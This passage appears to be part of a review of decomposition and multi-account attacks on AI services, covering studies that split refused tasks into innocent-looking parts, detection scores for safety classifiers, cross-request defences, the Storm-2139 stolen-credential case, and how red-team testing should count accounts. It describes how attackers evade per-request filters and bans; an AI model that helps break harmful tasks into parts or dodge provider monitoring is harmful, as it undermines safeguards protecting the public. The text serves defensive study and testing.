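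The pattern was similar when the goal was working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of cases, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. Llama 2 70B gained almost as much from the two smaller Claude 3 models, but some other weak models gained much less. Mixtral, for example, rose from 25% alone to 31% with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 judged the code, so these figures are less certain than the hand-labelled image results.

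In one experiment, on manipulative social media posts, Jones and colleagues needed such long prompts that rate limits made testing a single frontier model take days, so they tested fewer models. An attacker with one account would have had the same difficulty, but could have avoided it by dividing the work among 20 accounts.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a provider can detect this kind of division when all the requests come from one user. They wrote 50 difficult biology questions that well-protected models usually refuse. A weak model broke each question into innocent-looking parts, a strong model answered the parts, and the weak model used those answers to pick from the original question's multiple-choice options. With GPT-5 as the strong model, the best version of this attack produced correct answers to 50.6% of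 the questions, compared with 13.3% for PAIR, 13.0% for Crescendo and 1.3% for asking directly. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses.

The individual parts of a divided task were hard to detect. The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The safety classifier Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

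One cross-request defence keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and has a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the most recent ones, because an attacker can push suspicious prompts out of a recent history by sending harmless ones. However, adding many harmless prompts still caused many more false alarms.

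### When the provider cannot link the accounts

That defence assumes the provider can trace every request to one user. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. If three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful task, they may belong to three strangers with harmless purposes or to one person who will combine the answers. If the provider receives identical data in both cases, any rule it applies must treat them the same way.

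The researchers built 91 harmful tasks that text models refuse when asked directly, averaging about four parts each. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. A defence was allowed to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten defence policies either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. On kinds of task new to the defences, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second.

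If a policy blocks 1% of lookalike requests, cannot distinguish the attacker's requests from them, and decides on each request independently, all four parts of a task will pass with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%. One retry for each part raises this to more than 99.9%.

Stricter limits on false alarms would make the defence weaker still, yet even these limits affect many people. The overall share of harmless requests blocked is

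β = π · m + (1 − π) · b

where π is the share of harmless requests that are lookalikes, m the share of lookalikes blocked and b the share of other harmless requests blocked. If 2% of harmless requests are lookalikes, a policy at both limits would block about 5,100 of every million harmless requests.

Sun and colleagues found that a provider can benefit from treating new accounts with more suspicion if ordinary users ask for these parts from established accounts and attackers always use new ones. This advantage disappears when attackers can retry and learn from what the provider allows. In one test, an attacker who did this succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who always used the same approach. The researchers conclude that a provider needs something more, such as reliable links between identities, a real cost for each new account, or control over how people use the answers.

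The tests covered only text models, but the argument about accounts also applies to a spoken sentence requested in pieces or a scene built from separate pictures. It applies less to repeated attempts to get a single prohibited picture, because the last request produces the harm by itself and an output filter can still catch that picture.

Under a zero-retention contract, a provider agrees not to keep a customer's prompts and outputs. Per-request filters still work, but a similarity check needs some record of earlier requests. Chen and colleagues' detector stores 256 numbers in place of each picture, partly for privacy, but whether a contract permits even that depends on its wording. Without such a record, a provider that counts 50 refusals cannot tell whether one person reworded the same prompt 50 times or 50 users of the customer's app each made one bad request. The customer may be able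 to tell, so the provider has to rely on the customer to do the monitoring.

### Storm-2139

Identity checks and bans depend on an account being used by the person who opened it. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over the use of stolen access to AI services. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group's members collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources, used them to enter the customers' accounts, and resold the access with instructions for making prohibited content, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

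The services included Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service and the image generator DALL-E, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use of Its Generative AI Services*. CyberScoop reported that the accounts produced thousands of images that violated the companies' rules. Microsoft also alleges in its amended complaint that one defendant had what appeared to be stolen keys for Google's services, so the problem probably affected more than one provider.

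Microsoft divides the group into people who created the tools, people who supplied them to customers, and people who used them to make images. The court allowed the company to seize a website that was central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names because of possible criminal investigations. These are Microsoft's allegations. By its own assessment, the seizure disrupted and deterred the group.

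Someone using a stolen key sends requests under the victim's payment history, identity checks and rate limits. If the provider bans the account, the victim loses the service and the thief moves to another key. Many people may share one stolen key, so its history may contain several unrelated searches mixed with the victim's normal work. A provider can look for a sudden change in what an account requests, such as when a business that has only made product pictures starts asking for pictures of celebrities. This check requires a record of past requests, which zero-retention customers have asked the provider not to keep.

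### What an exempted test account measures

Providers may exempt testers from bans and rate limits, because a red-team exercise could otherwise end within an hour. This is reasonable, but the result then describes the model and its filters, not the service attackers face. If an attack succeeds after 40 requests from an exempted account, the tester still doesn't know whether the provider would have blocked an ordinary account sooner.

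A test from an ordinary account can mislead in the other direction. If the service suspends an account after ten refusals, the tester may record the attack as a failure. But the attacker's own program keeps the record of earlier attempts, so the attacker can continue from another account without losing progress. Li and colleagues make the same point about attacks on classifiers. If the attack succeeds after 39 refusals, the attacker needs four accounts, and the practical protection depends on what four accounts cost.

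A tester should therefore run both kinds of test, with the provider's permission to use accounts that it may suspend. The first measures how often the attack works within the query budget. The second measures how many requests pass before a warning or suspension, and how many accounts each success uses up. Feng and colleagues kept the defences active throughout their experiments so that the systems could reject queries or ban accounts at every stage. If the provider delays its bans to hide what triggered them, as Chen and colleagues suggest, the tester should not assume that the last request before a suspension caused it.

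The ordinary accounts should also include harmless heavy users, such as a designer who revises one poster 40 times. A test with only attacks would make a service look very secure even if it suspended the designer as quickly as the attacker.
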